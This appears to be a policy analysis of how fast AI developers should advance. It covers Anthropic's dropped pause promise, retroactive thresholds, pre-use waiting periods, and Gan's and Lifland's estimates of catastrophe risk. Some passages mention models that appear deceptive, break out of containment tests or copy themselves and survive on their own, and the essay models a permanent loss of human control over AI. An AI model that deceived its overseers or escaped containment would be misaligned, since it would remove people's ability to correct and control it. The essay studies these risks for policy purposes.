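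Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, at first disliked Anthropic's new policy but later came to view it more positively. Dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A real pause could also have shown governments how serious the danger was. But Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they preferred honesty to a promise it would not keep. They also welcomed its new risk reports and public safety goals, though the company largely judges its own progress.

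The old promise also gave Anthropic a reason not to say that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could mean an expensive pause. The promise could therefore lengthen the detection delay, even though it was meant to protect against late safeguards. Outside reviewers with access to the test results would reduce this problem without removing the promise.

Anthropic has delayed training and release since dropping the promise, which suggests that the promise was not its only restraint. But competitors, customers and governments can't base their plans on future delays that the company is free to skip.

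### Should old thresholds still count?

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a short proposal, suggests that developers act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. This would make it harder to move thresholds as models approach them. In 2020, for example, developers might have promised to pause if AI appeared deceptive, broke out of containment in a simple test, or showed some ability to act as an agent. Models have since done all of these things or come close. Under the proposal, developers would pause until safety researchers agreed on the right safeguards and developers had put them in place.

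Following every old threshold has some appeal, because people who set a threshold years in advance don't yet have a finished model to sell, but they also know less. In 2023, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as grounds for stronger safeguards. It later decided that the level it had chosen did not justify ASL-3 protections, and treated the capability as a reason for more testing instead. A developer that had to follow every old threshold could not make this kind of correction.

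It is also unclear what people would have written in 2020, and today's critics may imagine stricter promises than anyone would have made. A more practical rule would apply to thresholds that companies have published. A company could tighten a threshold immediately but loosen it only after outside review, and the looser threshold would not apply to any model already in training.

### Slowing research to lengthen the warning

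Developers can slow progress before a warning arrives, rather than pausing after it, so that every warning leaves more time to respond. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a US law. One is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A government agency could extend the waiting period.

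Anthropic will try a version of this on its own. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable.

A waiting period delays the next model by less than its own length, because researchers keep working with the old model. If the new model would make research *s* times as fast, a wait of *w* days delays its successor by about

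w × (1 − 1/s) days.

A 14-day wait delays the next model by seven days if the new model doubles the speed of research, but by just over two days if it adds only 20 percent. The delay grows as AI contributes more to research, which is also when warnings are likely to be shortest.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much these measures would delay AI that can fully automate AI research. The estimates for the two waiting periods assume that both periods stay in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The last two columns of the table add each delay to the lead time in the earlier example, where the safeguard takes eight months to build.

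| Measure | Estimated delay | Chance of being late if σ = 0.3 | Chance of being late if σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 9% | 33% |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days | 8% | 32% |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | 6% | 30% |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | 1% | 22% |

The longest wait almost eliminates late safeguards when lead times are predictable, but it prevents only about a third of them when lead times vary widely, because many lead times are then too short by more than two months.

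The six-week delay has so little effect in Lifland's estimate because research continues in the meantime. But thieves can't steal a model that doesn't exist yet, so the delay does give Anthropic six more weeks to secure that model's weights. Waiting periods also give a developer time to test a model before relying on it for research. Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to finish a full round of tests in about a month, so 14 days may be too short, while 60 to 90 days should usually be enough.

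Some critics want much longer waits. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that waiting 14 days for each of six model generations would gain less than three months in total, even if no progress happened during the waits. Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer period unless its competitors do the same.

Johnson reports two broader ways of slowing down that Amodei would accept. Governments could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block the training and release of new models that lack matching safeguards. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. Blocking models this way would in effect turn an if-then commitment into law, so uncertain tests and late warnings would cause the same problems. Lifland prefers to limit computing power, which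 doesn't require anyone to notice a dangerous capability first.

The limits on pretraining loss that Pachocki proposed at OpenAI would restrict capability itself. If companies could pass each limit only after their safeguards were ready, delays in building safeguards would slow progress without leaving people unprotected. But because pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, a developer could still produce a dangerous model while staying within the limit.

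Anthropic's waiting period isn't part of its formal safety policy. Version 3.4 of that policy, from July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to propose a broader policy framework on the pace of research.

### When is a delay wasted?

Extra time is useful only if people do something with it. Gan's model of a regulator who wants to cap monthly risk, with at most a year's delay, shows how much this matters. The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. A company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and its risk at any moment is

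hazard = [h + k × (speed of progress)] × e^(−S).

Here *h* is the danger from using a model at the current capability level, *k* is the danger from each further step in capability, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. An increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard. Slowing down doesn't reduce the number of steps, and it adds months spent with each dangerous model. If *S* doesn't grow, slowing down can therefore make a catastrophe more likely.

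For a short pause, the reduction in total hazard per month is about

mA − w,

where *m* is the monthly growth in safety knowledge, *A* is the total hazard still ahead and *w* is the hazard of standing still. In Gan's main scenario, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.39. At the start, *m* is 0.086 and *w* is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.12 of the total. The benefit shrinks over time and becomes negative after almost 16 months, when the current model is already dangerous and there is little hazard left ahead to reduce.

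This is a problem for any commitment to pause only when a dangerous capability appears, because such pauses tend to come late, when they are worth least in the model.

The best plans in the model start with safety research. In one, the company uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then develops AI at the original pace. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The table compares this plan with a cheaper one. A productivity of 1 means safety research works as well as in Gan's main estimate.

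| Plan | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Customer services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | None |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| The same plan with less productive research | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| Cheapest plan of this type that meets the monthly cap | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The cheapest plan begins with only 7.5 months of safety research, but a regulator can rely on it only after ruling out productivity below 1. The more cautious plan works with productivity as low as 0.69, but it leaves customers without service for 30 months.

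If safety research achieves nothing, the effect of a delay on the chance of catastrophe depends on the type of delay. Slowing capability research enough to cause a year's delay raises the chance by 5 percentage points. Making researchers use models that are 21 months old raises it by 17 points, because most of the delay comes near the end, when the models in use are most dangerous. This rule resembles Amodei's waiting period, but the wait is far longer. A year's pause at the beginning lowers the chance by about 5 points, even if nothing is learned during it, because the company later has more computing power and passes through the dangerous levels faster.

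These results are illustrative because Gan based the main inputs on the AI Futures Project's judgments. Surveys of AI researchers give a median chance of catastrophe of 5 to 10 percent, compared with the 75 percent used in the model. A lower figure doesn't change the minimum productivity each plan needs, but it would make the benefits much smaller. The model also assumes that the company obeys the rules, that someone can measure the hazard, and that early safety research protects later models completely. If half of the knowledge from that research became obsolete and safety research grew three times as productive as models improved, the best time to start a year's pause would move from the beginning to the ninth month.

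### How long can a company afford to wait?

Gan's one-year limit comes from an AI Futures Project estimate of how long the closest rival country would need to catch up if the leading country stopped. The project puts the current lead at four to eight months. Competition within the United States is tighter, and Amodei called even a six-week delay there "very substantial."

A law that applied to every US company would remove much of the disadvantage of falling behind domestic competitors, but it would not slow foreign ones. Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks very small. Amodei and Lifland therefore disagree about both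 how long the safeguards will take and what rivals will do.

Amodei also expects Anthropic's example to lead other companies to adopt its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company trying to lead by example also encourages others to compete with it on capability. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field.

A pause of a few months could cover most delays to a filter or a monitoring system. In the earlier example, the eight-month safeguard was late by three months on average, even with the wide spread of lead times. A pause of up to a year could not make up for starting a three-year security project too late. Weak security also makes any pause less useful, because a government that steals the leading model's weights doesn't have to catch up.
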